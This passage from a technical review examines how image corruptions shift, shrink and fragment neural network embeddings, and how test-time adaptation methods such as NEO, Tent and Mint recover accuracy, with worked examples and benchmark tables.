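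A stream that changes from one corruption to another over time is easier to handle than a shuffled one, where neighbouring pictures have different shifts. Murphy and colleagues replaced NEO's equal weighting with a moving average that gives earlier pictures gradually less weight. They tested it on all 15 corruptions in random order, with 512 pictures of each and no signal when the type changed. It was more accurate than CoTTA, which needs far more computing resources, but less accurate than Surgeon. Reducing the weight of earlier pictures quickly worked best: average accuracy was 54.4% when each new batch contributed 5% of the moving average, and 56.6% when it contributed half. This variant has not solved the shuffled case, where giving earlier pictures less weight does not help.

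Unbalanced classes cause a different error, because the mean then contains information about the class. If a stream contains only clean inputs of class A from the four-point example, their mean is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two logits are equal at each of these points, so the correction has erased the difference between A and B.

A result from Murphy and colleagues seems to contradict this, but the two are compatible under neural collapse. They estimated the shift from 50 pictures of a single ImageNet class, and accuracy on the other 999 classes rose by more than 3 points. Their estimate equals the global shift plus that class's centroid and its own shift. If the centroids are equally spaced around the origin, subtracting one of them lowers the logit of its own class and raises the other 999 by the same small amount, so the order of those 999 does not change. Accuracy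 would fall on the class that supplied the pictures, but the test excluded that class.

Hwang and colleagues raise the same problem for batch normalisation. When pictures arrive in long runs of one class, even a large batch yields statistics that reflect the class more than the corruption. Their alternative, OriTTA, chooses a new origin before any test picture arrives instead of estimating a centre from the stream. It generates one artificial image for each class, uses these images and the head's weights to choose the origin, and places a target point for each class around it. It then adjusts the network's normalisation parameters to bring reliable test embeddings closer to those targets. On ViT-Base, with one picture at a time, it reached 65.6% on shuffled streams and 66.2% when each class arrived as one block. On CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes, using the old origin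 lowered the result by 2.0 points. Hwang and colleagues did not compare OriTTA directly with NEO.

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a larger drop for some groups of pictures. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), using new batch-normalisation statistics lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 91.2% on a dataset divided into groups, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 70.9% to 61.8%. The overall mean and variance mostly describe the common groups, so normalising with them can shift a rare group's features in the wrong direction.

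Pictures from outside the classifier's classes can also corrupt the estimate. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) added such pictures to streams of CIFAR-100-C. Recomputing the mean and variance from the stream lowered accuracy on the known classes from 25.3% to 21.2% when the added pictures were pure noise, but raised it from 26.3% to 30.6% when they were photographs of house numbers. Noise evidently pulls the mean and variance further from the values that suit the known classes than house numbers do.

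Small batches make any such estimate less reliable. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) covers all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C and finds that batch-normalisation adaptation improves steadily as batches get larger. The paper also warns that average accuracy can hide the conditions in which adaptation does harm or has no effect.

### Distortion types in latent space

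The failure on shuffled corruptions implies that different distortions move the features in different ways. Murphy and colleagues examined this for ViT-Base by estimating the mean embedding under one corruption and using it to correct pictures with another. This worked well between some corruptions, notably among the types of noise and among the types of blur. The mean embeddings within each of these families also had high cosine similarity. So the shared shift depends on the type of distortion, and related distortions move the embeddings in similar directions.

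The brain scans that Mielcarz and colleagues studied point the same way, since NeuroVFM's embeddings formed separate groups by artefact in a two-dimensional plot. Neither result says how accurately one could identify the distortion of a single picture from its embedding. That depends on how far apart the shifts are compared with the ordinary variation between pictures. Suppose that two equally common corruptions move the global centroid by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and that the embeddings are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ along the line joining the two new centroids. A flat boundary halfway between them then identifies the corruption correctly with probability

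$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2\|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Centroids one standard deviation apart allow 69% accuracy, two allow 84%, and four allow 98%. Only the variation along that line counts, so two corruptions can be easy to tell apart even if the pictures within each vary enormously in other directions.

Cosine similarity between the shifts ignores their length, so it does not answer the question either. The shifts from two severities of the same noise could have a cosine of 1 and still produce completely separate groups. Schneider and colleagues found that channel statistics generally moved further from their clean values as severity increased.

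If the type of distortion is easy to read from the features, a classifier could in principle sort a mixed stream of pictures by distortion type and keep a separate mean for each group. The poor results on shuffled corruptions apply to a single set of statistics for all pictures, so they would not rule this out. But the pictures would have to be grouped by distortion rather than by class, because a mean computed for one class has the problem described above.

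### What remains after correction

Sreeram and colleagues also tested methods that adjust more of the network, so we can compare how much each kind of correction recovers. Their ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on clean pictures and 18.2% at severity 5, which leaves about 58 points to recover.

| Method | What it adjusts | Accuracy (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | Mean of the embedding | 22.1 | 7 |
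| New batch-normalisation statistics | Mean and variance of each channel | 31.7 | 23 |
| Tent | The same, and each channel's learnt scale and offset | 42.9 | 43 |
| ETA | As Tent, but learning only from selected pictures | 48.4 | 52 |

Tent and ETA adjust the network's scales and offsets to make its predictions more confident, without changing the filters. Even so, ETA recovers about half of the lost accuracy. For many misclassified pictures, the original filters must therefore still have computed enough to identify the object, but their outputs reached later layers in the wrong proportions. Re-centring leaves some accuracy unrecovered, but that alone is not evidence that the distortion destroyed the relevant features.

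The same holds for ViT-Base. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that Tent raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 61.7%. Under reduced contrast, Tent raised it from 32.6% to 66.5%, where NEO had reached 58.2%. Tent needs more images for these gains. Murphy and colleagues measured 56.3% for Tent and 59.2% for NEO with only 512 images per corruption.

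The larger gains come with a risk that simple re-centring avoids. A method that makes predictions more confident can reinforce its own mistakes until the network assigns nearly everything to a few classes. DeYO was slightly more accurate than ETA in tests by Sreeram and colleagues. But when Hwang and colleagues ran DeYO on foggy pictures that arrived one at a time, its accuracy fell below 5% in 66 of 100 runs.

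Some of the remaining loss must come from changes that no adjustment of means and variances can undo. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) argues that corruptions also alter properties of the feature distribution that normalisation alone cannot correct. The channel with added noise showed a more basic limit. Its distribution was Gaussian before and after the distortion, so re-estimating the mean and variance restored it perfectly, but most activations above the threshold belonged to the wrong inputs.

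Information missing from the pictures may explain some of the remaining errors, but not all of them. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, ResNet-50 reached only 36.0% accuracy with ETA. ViT-Base classified 57.0% of such pictures correctly without adaptation, so many of the pictures that ResNet-50 still got wrong contained enough information to be classified correctly.

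## Shrinking features and falling variance

A distortion can also weaken a network's response to a picture. The activation vectors get shorter, or the embeddings of different pictures move closer together, and subtracting a shared vector reverses neither change. Weak features produce logits that are close together, which readily explains a loss of confidence. They are a weaker explanation for wrong answers, because an embedding that shrinks without changing direction may still be classified correctly.

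### Reversion to a constant prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' predictions often approached a constant on inputs unlike their training data. This contradicts the common belief that networks behave erratically on such inputs and make confident mistakes. The constant was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10%.

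Their explanation starts from a single layer, $a_{l+1} = \phi(W_l a_l + b_l)$, and runs as follows:

1. After training, each weight matrix $W_l$ stretches a few directions strongly and passes on little from the others. Clean activations lie mostly along the strong directions.
2. Distorted activations lie less along them, so the signal $W_l a_l$, the part of the sum that depends on the picture, is shorter.
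3. The same thing happens in the next layers, and the signal fades further.
4. The biases $b_l$ are the same for every picture, so they make up a growing share of what the later layers receive.
5. The output approaches what the biases alone would produce, which in a trained network is close to the optimal constant.

Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten. It turns clean activations of (3, 1) into (6, 0.1) and distorted activations of (1, 3) into (2, 0.3). The two inputs are equally long, but the distorted output is about a third as long as the clean one.

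Kang and colleagues measured two ratios. The first compares the average squared length of the signal for distorted and clean inputs. The second is the share of an activation vector's squared length that lies along the layer's strongest directions, the top singular vectors of $W_l$, which form the columns of $V$:

$$\frac{\overline{\|W_l\, a_l(x')\|^2}}{\overline{\|W_l\, a_l(x)\|^2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\|V^\top a_l\|^2}{\|a_l\|^2}$$

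In the example, the first ratio is 0.11, and the second falls from 90% for the clean activations to 10% for the distorted ones.

Kang and colleagues computed both ratios for a four-layer network on rotated MNIST digits and a ResNet-20 on noisy CIFAR-10 images. In the later layers, the signal weakened as rotation or noise increased, and more so with depth. The share along the strongest directions also fell. Rescaling a layer changes neither ratio, so differences in scale between layers cannot explain these trends. When they set the signal to zero at a late layer, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

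The trends also appeared in a ResNet-50 on sketches and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Layer normalisation gives each picture's activations a standard spread, but the next layer's signal can still shrink if the activations point away from the directions that layer's weights amplify most.

A signal can fade while displacements grow with depth. If a distortion shortens an embedding from length 10 to length 2, the displacement must be at least 8 long, even if the distortion added nothing new. A long displacement may therefore reflect lost signal.

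### How general the reversion is

Kang and colleagues tested this more widely on eight datasets, including ImageNet, furniture in several styles, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The image networks were ResNets and a VGG-style network, and the only transformer, DistilBERT, classified text. They used a discriminator to score how much each test set differed from the training data, then measured how far the outputs were from the optimal constant. Outputs were generally closer to the constant on test sets that were easier to tell from the training data.

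Only two of the test sets, CIFAR-10-C and a set of blurred faces, used synthetic corruptions. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the test examples that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant.

For a classifier with equally common classes, approaching the best constant prediction is the same as becoming less certain. This might happen only because all the outputs get smaller. Kang and colleagues tested this explanation with networks that predict a number and its variance, for which the best constant prediction has a high variance. The predicted variance rose as the distortion increased on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so smaller outputs cannot be the whole explanation.

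Kang and colleagues also derived part of the mechanism for the simplified case of deep networks without biases, trained on two classes by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If such a network fits its training data with a large margin, its features for inputs like the training data must have a large norm on average. If it is also deeper and wider than the task requires, training pushes every weight matrix towards rank one, so each layer passes on little more than a single direction. Inputs whose features have little or no component along that direction in any layer then produce small outputs, up to a term that does not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that distorted inputs are of this kind, since training never adjusts the network to them.

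A second result covers networks with a single bias, in the last layer. With the classes labelled +1 and −1, the learnt bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples with the smallest margin. If 60 of 100 such examples belong to the +1 class, the bias favours that class, and if 50 do, it is zero. The bias therefore approximates the optimal constant only if these examples have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

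### When a weaker signal changes the answer

A two-class example shows the difference between losing confidence and changing the answer. Suppose the features contribute 4 to the logit of the true class A and 1 to the logit of class B, with biases of 0 and 0.5. If a distortion multiplies both contributions by $s$, the logits become $4s$ and $s + 0.5$, and the margin is $3s - 0.5$.

| $s$ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin | Probability of A (%) |
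|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 56 |
| 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38 |

The predicted class changes once $s$ falls below 1/6, long after confidence has started to fall. Confidence in the wrong class, B, then rises and reaches 62% when the signal is gone. Every picture then gets the same prediction, which would be the best constant prediction if 62% of the training pictures belonged to B.

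Without the biases, the margin would be $3s$, and shrinkage could not change the answer. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so its optimal constant favours none of them, and a shorter embedding does little to explain errors there. The embedding must usually change direction too. Shrinkage in an earlier layer can cause this, because the biases of the following layers stay the same size while the signal shrinks. A weaker signal also makes the answer easier to change. At $s = 0.25$, a further change of just over 0.25 in the margin is enough, compared with 2.5 for the clean picture.

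Kang and colleagues showed that a suitable training objective can make reversion useful. They let networks abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained one network to predict the reward of each option. On CIFAR-10, its best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it should abstain when its output reverts to that constant. It abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, whereas a standard classifier almost never abstained.

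*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts the result as a counterexample to the view that networks' outputs diverge far from the training data. It also argues that convergence can be more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an absurd value. The argument applies best to networks that predict a quantity, such as a patient's age. In a classifier with many balanced classes, confidence falls, which is a visible warning.

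### Variance collapse in CLIP

CLIP encodes pictures and captions separately and scales all the embeddings to length 1. It classifies a picture by choosing the caption (such as "a photo of a dog") whose embedding has the largest inner product with the picture's. The caption embeddings act as a classification head without biases. Because its length is fixed, the final image embedding cannot shrink when the picture is distorted, so any loss of signal must show up in another way.

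Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, found that corruption makes CLIP's image embeddings more alike, and called this variance collapse. With $K$ classes, they define the variance between classes and the variance within them as

$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac1K \sum_c \|\mu_c - \mu_G\|^2, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac1K \sum_c \overline{\|h(x) - \mu_c\|^2}$$

where the bar is an average over the pictures in class $c$. They computed both on CIFAR-100-C for all 15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean pictures, which makes 76 conditions. Both variances fell as severity rose. Across the conditions, between-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy, within-class variance 0.86 and total variance 0.94.

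The 76 conditions are not independent. Each corruption contributes five that differ only in severity, and severity can lower both variance and accuracy without one causing the other. The correlation of 0.86 is also hard to explain as simple cause and effect, because tighter classes would normally be easier to separate, yet accuracy was lower where classes were tighter. *HOLE* (2025) found that a vision transformer's classes broke into small, mostly unmixed clusters under corruption, so a fall in variance need not mean that classes merge.

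For unit-length embeddings and equally common classes, the sum of the two variances is exactly

$$V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}} = 1 - \|\mu_G\|^2$$

So total variance falls if and only if the global centroid gets longer. Variance collapse is closely related to the shared shift because a component added to every picture's feature vector takes up part of the vector's fixed length and leaves less for everything else.

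Bao and colleagues' theory describes this dilution. They model an embedding, before scaling to length 1, as four separate parts. In a simplified notation, $m$ is the squared length of the part that identifies the class, $r$ that of irrelevant content such as the background, $d$ that of a corruption signal common to all pictures, and $n$ that of random noise. The last two grow with severity $s$. For two equally common classes and many pictures, the variances approach

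$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{m}{m + r + s^2(d + n)}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{r + s^2 n}{m + r + s^2(d + n)}$$

Between-class variance always falls as severity increases. Within-class variance also falls if $d$ is large enough that $rd > nm$. With $m = r = n = 4$ and $d = 8$, both variances are 0.5 for clean pictures. At $s = 1$, between-class variance is 0.2 and within-class variance is 0.4. Without the common signal, within-class variance would instead rise to 0.67. Bao and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents the corruption in the embedding, which dilutes the features that identify the class.

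The ratio of the two variances is $m/(r + s^2 n)$, which does not contain $d$. The common signal lowers both variances by the same factor, so it doesn't make the classes harder to tell apart, but the noise does. In this model, variance collapse and the errors therefore have largely different causes. Real corruptions may not fit this model as well, since a common signal that points towards one caption would favour that class.

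### The correction and the accuracy it recovers

The true classes are unknown at test time, so Bao and colleagues' method, Mint, uses CLIP's own predictions instead. For each batch, it adjusts the learnt scales in the encoder's layer normalisation to increase the variance between predicted classes. This moves embeddings away from the global mean and towards the means of their predicted classes. Mint keeps running averages of the means and of the updates, so it can work even on one picture at a time. It also blends the caption embeddings with the running class means, giving the class means half the weight after 10,000 pictures.

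The theory predicts that the adjustment weakens the common corruption signal, and that it also strengthens the class-related features if the predictions depend more on the true class than on noise and irrelevant content. The table gives average accuracy at severity 5 for three sizes of CLIP.

| CLIP version | Benchmark | Unadapted (%) | Mint, one picture at a time (%) | Mint, batches of 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
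| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10-C | 59.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100-C | 35.8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet-C | 39.6 | 45.8 | 47.0 |

Mint can help even when most of CLIP's predictions are wrong. Under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100-C, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 19.7% to 29.4%. For the four corruptions that Bao and colleagues examined in detail, the true between-class variance rose along with accuracy. This intervention is better evidence that variance matters than the correlation is, but Mint also changes the caption embeddings and the balance among features, and those changes may explain some of the gain.

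### Loss of uniformity

In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) used a different measure of the same crowding, a uniformity loss that averages $\exp(-\|h_1 - h_2\|^2)$ over pairs of unit-length embeddings. The loss equals 1 if all the embeddings coincide and falls as they spread out. They tested a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on ImageNet-C at severity 5, the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, and the drawings and other renditions of ImageNet-R.

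| Pictures | Accuracy (%) | Entropy of predictions | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.0 | 0.75 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.9 | 1.22 | 0.538 |
| Brightness | 54.8 | 1.06 | 0.601 |
| Fog | 34.4 | 1.68 | 0.665 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0 | 3.77 | 0.855 |
| Mean of ImageNet-C | 23.1 | 2.40 | 0.715 |

If all pairs of embeddings were equally far apart, losses of 0.513 and 0.715 would correspond to squared distances of 0.67 and 0.34. By this estimate, corruption roughly halved the typical squared distance. Low accuracy can occur without such crowding. CLIP was about as inaccurate on ImageNet-A as on foggy images, but its embeddings stayed almost as spread out as on ordinary ImageNet.

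Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose under every corruption. CLIP's fixed scaling helps explain this. CLIP divides each inner product by 0.01 before computing probabilities, so if one caption leads its only rival by 0.05, their logits differ by 5 and confidence is 99%. If a common signal reduces the lead to 0.025, confidence falls to 92%, even though the captions stay in the same order.

Adachi and colleagues interpret the crowding as a loss of information. They argue that the embeddings are likely to become less diverse because a corrupted picture cannot contain more information about the original than the original does. This argument depends on the assumption that random variation in the embedding of a given original hardly changes, which is doubtful for noise. Crowding also need not destroy information, because points that have only moved closer together can be spread out again. Bao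 and colleagues' gains suggest that part of the contraction is reversible in this way.

Adachi and colleagues' method, UnInfo, increases the spread of the embeddings first and the confidence of the predictions later. It improved accuracy under every corruption they tested. Naming the corruption in the caption lowered average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 23.1% to 22.7%. When they used CLIP to identify the corruption, it was right for 79% of foggy pictures but only 24% of pictures overall. The theory that the encoder records the corruption could still be true, because a signal can be present in the image embedding without matching any caption.

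### Norm, variance and rank

Researchers use words such as "collapse" for shorter activations, lower variance and lower rank, but each can occur without the others, as the four-point example shows. The head uses only the first coordinate, and its accuracy stays at 100% under every change in the table.

| Change to the embeddings | Mean squared length | Total variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
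| None | 10 | 10 | 1.22 |
| Halve both coordinates | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.22 |
| Add (0, 4) | 26 | 10 | 1.22 |
| Add a third coordinate of $\sqrt{10}$, then restore the original length | 10 | 5 | 1.22 |
| Move each point to $(\pm\sqrt{10}, 0)$ on its own side | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Kang and colleagues' networks resemble the second row in that the signal gets shorter. CLIP resembles the fourth row because a common component lowers the variance of its fixed-length embeddings. Uniform scaling does not change effective rank, so *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses it to distinguish a loss of dimensions from a change in norm during self-supervised training. The brain scans showed that a distortion can change embeddings even when their effective rank stays stable.

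Rank can also describe the displacements rather than the embeddings, and then a higher value may accompany better accuracy. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise eight types of blood cell, penalising variation along the directions that distinguish the classes. Compared with networks that had only the usual penalty on large weights, this raised the effective rank of the displacements under 11 corruptions from 11.4 to 24.8, meaning that they spread over more directions. Average accuracy on corrupted pictures still rose, from 57.9% to 61.0%, while accuracy on clean ones was about the same.

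### Stronger features and confident errors

Adversarial perturbations can strengthen features instead of weakening them. When Kang and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, the norms of the activations grew throughout the network, and the outputs moved away from the optimal constant. They suggest that the attack aligns the activations with the directions the weights stretch most, as attacks that follow the loss gradient tend to do.

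Confidence can rise along with the features. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether low confidence reveals PGD attacks that change each pixel by at most about 1% of its range. They measured how often a randomly chosen attacked picture looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Low confidence scored 0.37, which means the classifier was usually more confident about the attacked picture. A score based on whether the prediction stays the same under mild changes, such as slight rotation or blur, reached 0.83.

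Ordinary corruptions can also strengthen features. In a network that estimates age from faces, Kang and colleagues found that blur reduced the norm of the activations, while impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values, increased it. The noise also raised the predicted ages, perhaps because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles. So a corruption that resembles a learnt feature can push the output away from the constant. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* reports that blur increased the pet-breed classifier's net response to background edits, while the strongest noise more than halved it. This response is not a feature norm, but its increase under blur is another reason not to expect every distortion to weaken a network's responses.

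Average uncertainty can rise while some errors remain confident. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) attributes some of CLIP's failures to a tendency to match a distorted picture to the nearest caption with high confidence, even though that caption is often wrong. After adaptation with Tent, which rewards confident predictions, CLIP's errors clustered above 95% confidence, and its mean accuracy was 25.2%. Adachi and colleagues' higher entropies are averages for unadapted CLIP, so the two results are compatible.

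Shin and Kim (2026) show in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that confidence alone may not reveal a feature shift, because it stays almost unchanged when the embedding moves slightly at right angles to the gradient of the confidence. The upward shift in the four-point example is an extreme case. Their detector therefore adds a second signal to confidence. It removes the main directions of variation from the embedding and measures how far the remainder lies from training examples of the predicted class. Across five networks, the combination ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data.

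## What happens to class clusters

The mean and covariance of a set of embeddings don't show where the classes lie relative to each other, which determines whether a classifier can tell them apart. In the four-point example, swapping the positions of one input from each class leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. But if the swap puts class A at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), no straight line can separate it from class B.

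Two methods show how the classes are arranged, based on which images are close to one another in the full latent space. Using the full space avoids the distortions of t-SNE and UMAP plots.

### Counting neighbours from the same class

The $k^*$ method of Kotyan and colleagues ranks all the other images by their distance from a given image and finds the first one from another class. The rank of that outsider, divided by the number of images in the given image's class, is its $k^*$ value:

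$$k^*(x) = \frac{\text{rank of the nearest neighbour from another class}}{\text{number of images in the class of } x}$$

The table works this out for three cat pictures from a class of five.

| Picture | Five nearest neighbours, in order | Rank of first outsider | $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep inside the cluster | cat, cat, cat, cat, dog | 5 | 1.0 |
| Nearer the edge | cat, cat, dog, cat, cat | 3 | 0.6 |
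| Among the dogs | dog, cat, cat, dog, cat | 1 | 0.2 |

A value of 1 means that every classmate is closer than any outsider. The value is lowest, at 1 divided by the class size, when the nearest neighbour is an outsider. Neighbours beyond the first outsider don't affect the value.

Kotyan and colleagues collect the values for all the images in a class and compute their skewness, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values:

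$$\gamma = \frac{\overline{(k^* - \mu)^3}}{\sigma^3}$$

They use it to sort classes into three patterns:

- A *fractured* class has a skewness above 0.5. Most values are low, because the class forms several small groups with other classes in between.
- An *overlapped* class has a skewness between −0.5 and 0.5. The values are spread fairly evenly, because some images lie deep inside the class and others in a region shared with another class.
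- A *clustered* class has a skewness below −0.5. Most values are high, and only images at the edge of the cluster have low ones.

The thresholds come from the group's observations rather than from theory. Skewness describes the shape of a distribution but not how high or low its values are. For example, equal numbers of the values 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 have a skewness of 0, so the class counts as overlapped even though every image has an image from another class close by.

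The label "fractured" covers two different situations. If a class of 50 images splits into ten tight groups of five, a typical image has a $k^*$ of 0.10. If the 50 images are scattered singly among other classes, a typical value is 0.02. If a few images in each class have higher values, both classes count as fractured, but only the second has mixed completely with its neighbours. The mean of $k^*$ separates the two cases better than the label does.

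### Crops, rotations and attacks

Kotyan and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-50 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 50 per class. For the crops, they kept a central square of the given width and enlarged it to 256 pixels. For the attack, they used PGD and limited how much each pixel value could change.

| Input | Mean $k^*$ | Fractured classes | Overlapped | Clustered | Accuracy (%) |
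|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.12 | 935 | 56 | 9 | 76 |
| Crop to 220 pixels | 0.08 | 985 | 11 | 4 | 68 |
| Crop to 140 pixels | 0.05 | 997 | 3 | 0 | 54 |
| Crop to 60 pixels | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.07 | 983 | 15 | 2 | 54 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.05 | 993 | 6 | 1 | 41 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.06 | 988 | 11 | 1 | 51 |
| Rotation by 120° | 0.04 | 999 | 1 | 0 | 29 |
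| PGD, limit 2/255 | 0.06 | 980 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 0.04 | 996 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Most classes were already fractured before any distortion, so the count of fractured classes can rise only a little. Of the 65 classes that were not fractured on unaltered images, only 15 remained so after the mildest crop. The mean of $k^*$ is more informative. It fell steadily as the crops got smaller. Both mean $k^*$ and accuracy were higher after a 90° rotation than after a 60° rotation, perhaps because right-angle turns keep horizontal and vertical edges horizontal or vertical.

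At 60 pixels, the mean reached 0.02, the lowest possible value for a class of 50, so the nearest neighbour of most images came from another class. The network still classified 16% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so it could still distinguish the classes to some extent.

Kotyan and colleagues warn that $k^*$ does not measure accuracy, since a class split into several well-separated pieces can be as easy to classify as one in a single cluster. The mean was 0.06 under both the weaker attack and a 90° rotation, but accuracy was 0% under the attack and 51% after the rotation. A ResNet-50 trained on attacked images had a slightly lower mean under the weaker attack, 0.05, but classified 51% of the images correctly.

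Five classes stayed clustered under the weaker attack even though every image was misclassified. This can happen if an attack moves most of a class to the same wrong place. The reflection in the four-point example does this, keeping both clusters intact while reversing every prediction.

Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found a similar movement in networks close to neural collapse. Small attacks broke up the even spacing of the classes and made the attacked examples "leap" from one class's position to another's. Earlier layers kept a more reliable class structure than later ones. In the last layer, attacked images may still form neat clusters, but at the wrong class's position.

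### Joining images as a threshold grows

*HOLE* uses persistent homology, a technique from topology that records how the structure of a set of points changes with the scale of observation. It considers only which points belong together:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of activation vectors.
2. Link every pair whose distance is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Images connected by a chain of links form one cluster.
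3. Raise $\varepsilon$ from zero and record each merger, until all the images belong to one cluster.

The mergers are the same as those in single-linkage clustering, an older method, so two classes can join through a few stray images between them, even if most of their members are far apart.

Two scores compare the clusters with the true classes. Let $C_j$ be the clusters, $T_c$ the $K$ classes and $N$ the number of images. Then

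$$P_{\text{global}} = \frac1N \sum_j \max_c |C_j \cap T_c|, \qquad P_{\text{class}} = \frac1K \sum_c \max_j \frac{|C_j \cap T_c|}{|T_c|}$$

Global purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster, so it falls when different classes merge into one cluster. Per-class purity is the largest share of a class's images found in any one cluster, averaged over the classes. It falls when a class splits across clusters. Suppose ten cat images form clusters of six and four, while ten dog images form one cluster. Global purity is 1, and per-class purity is 0.8. If all 20 images then join a single cluster, global purity falls to 0.5 and per-class purity rises to 1.

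The experiments used a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet and then on 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The table shows results for its last encoder layer, averaged over three samples of 200 CIFAR-10-C images, with 20 per class.

| Corruption (severity) | Clusters | Per-class purity | Global purity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 95.8 |
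| Gaussian noise (1) | 58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.7 |
| Gaussian noise (3) | 83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 75.2 |
| Gaussian noise (5) | 128 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 68.3 |
| Motion blur (5) | 94 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 81.8 |
| Fog (5) | 94 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 75.8 |
| JPEG compression (5) | 89 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 80.0 |

*HOLE* concludes that corruption splits the classes into more clusters without mixing them. Under the strongest noise, the number of clusters rose from 33 to 128 and per-class purity fell from 0.87 to 0.37. Global purity stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 in every condition.

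The increase under strong noise is too large to be due to sampling variation. In ten draws of 200 clean images, the number of clusters ranged from 18 to 52. The rise under the mildest noise is less certain because 58 clusters is just outside that range.

The strongest noise leaves a small core for each class and isolates most of the other images, rather than splitting each class into several subgroups, as "shattering" may suggest. With a per-class purity of 0.37, an average class has about 7 of its 20 images in its largest cluster. These largest clusters hold 74 images and number at most ten, so the other 126 images must be spread over at least 118 clusters, nearly all of which contain a single image.

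A cluster of one image is always pure, which helps keep global purity high. With 128 clusters and 200 images, global purity could not fall below 0.64 whatever the labels were. In the first layer of the same network, clean images formed 199 clusters with a purity of 1.00, even though the layer had hardly begun to group images by class.

One way to allow for this is to leave out one image of the most common class from each cluster and count how many of the rest belong to that class. On clean images, about 159 of the remaining 167 do, or 95%. Under the strongest noise, about 62 of 72 do, or 86%. By this count, corruption mixes the classes somewhat, but isolation is the larger effect.

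### How a broken cluster can keep its answers

A linear classification head divides the latent space with flat boundaries and classifies an image correctly if its features lie anywhere on the correct side of them. Images of the same class can therefore be far apart within that class's region without being misclassified.

Multiplying the second coordinate by ten in the four-point example produces such a case. Class A moves to (3, 10) and (3, −10), and class B to (−3, 10) and (−3, −10). Each point's nearest neighbour is now in the other class, 6 units away, while the other point in its own class is 20 units away. The head uses only the first coordinate, so all the margins remain 3 and accuracy remains 100%.

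In a ten-class network with a 768-dimensional embedding, at least 759 dimensions have no effect on the margins, but all 768 contribute to the distances between images. Noise in the irrelevant dimensions can therefore move images far from others in their class without changing the logits.

The *HOLE* results show that the network still classifies many isolated images correctly. Under the strongest noise, the largest groups hold 37% of the images, but accuracy is 68.3%. Even if the network classified every image in those groups correctly, correctly classified images outside them must make up at least 31% of the total. Motion blur and fog at severity 5 produced almost equal per-class purity, but accuracy was six points higher under motion blur. The next section covers how well class separability predicts accuracy.

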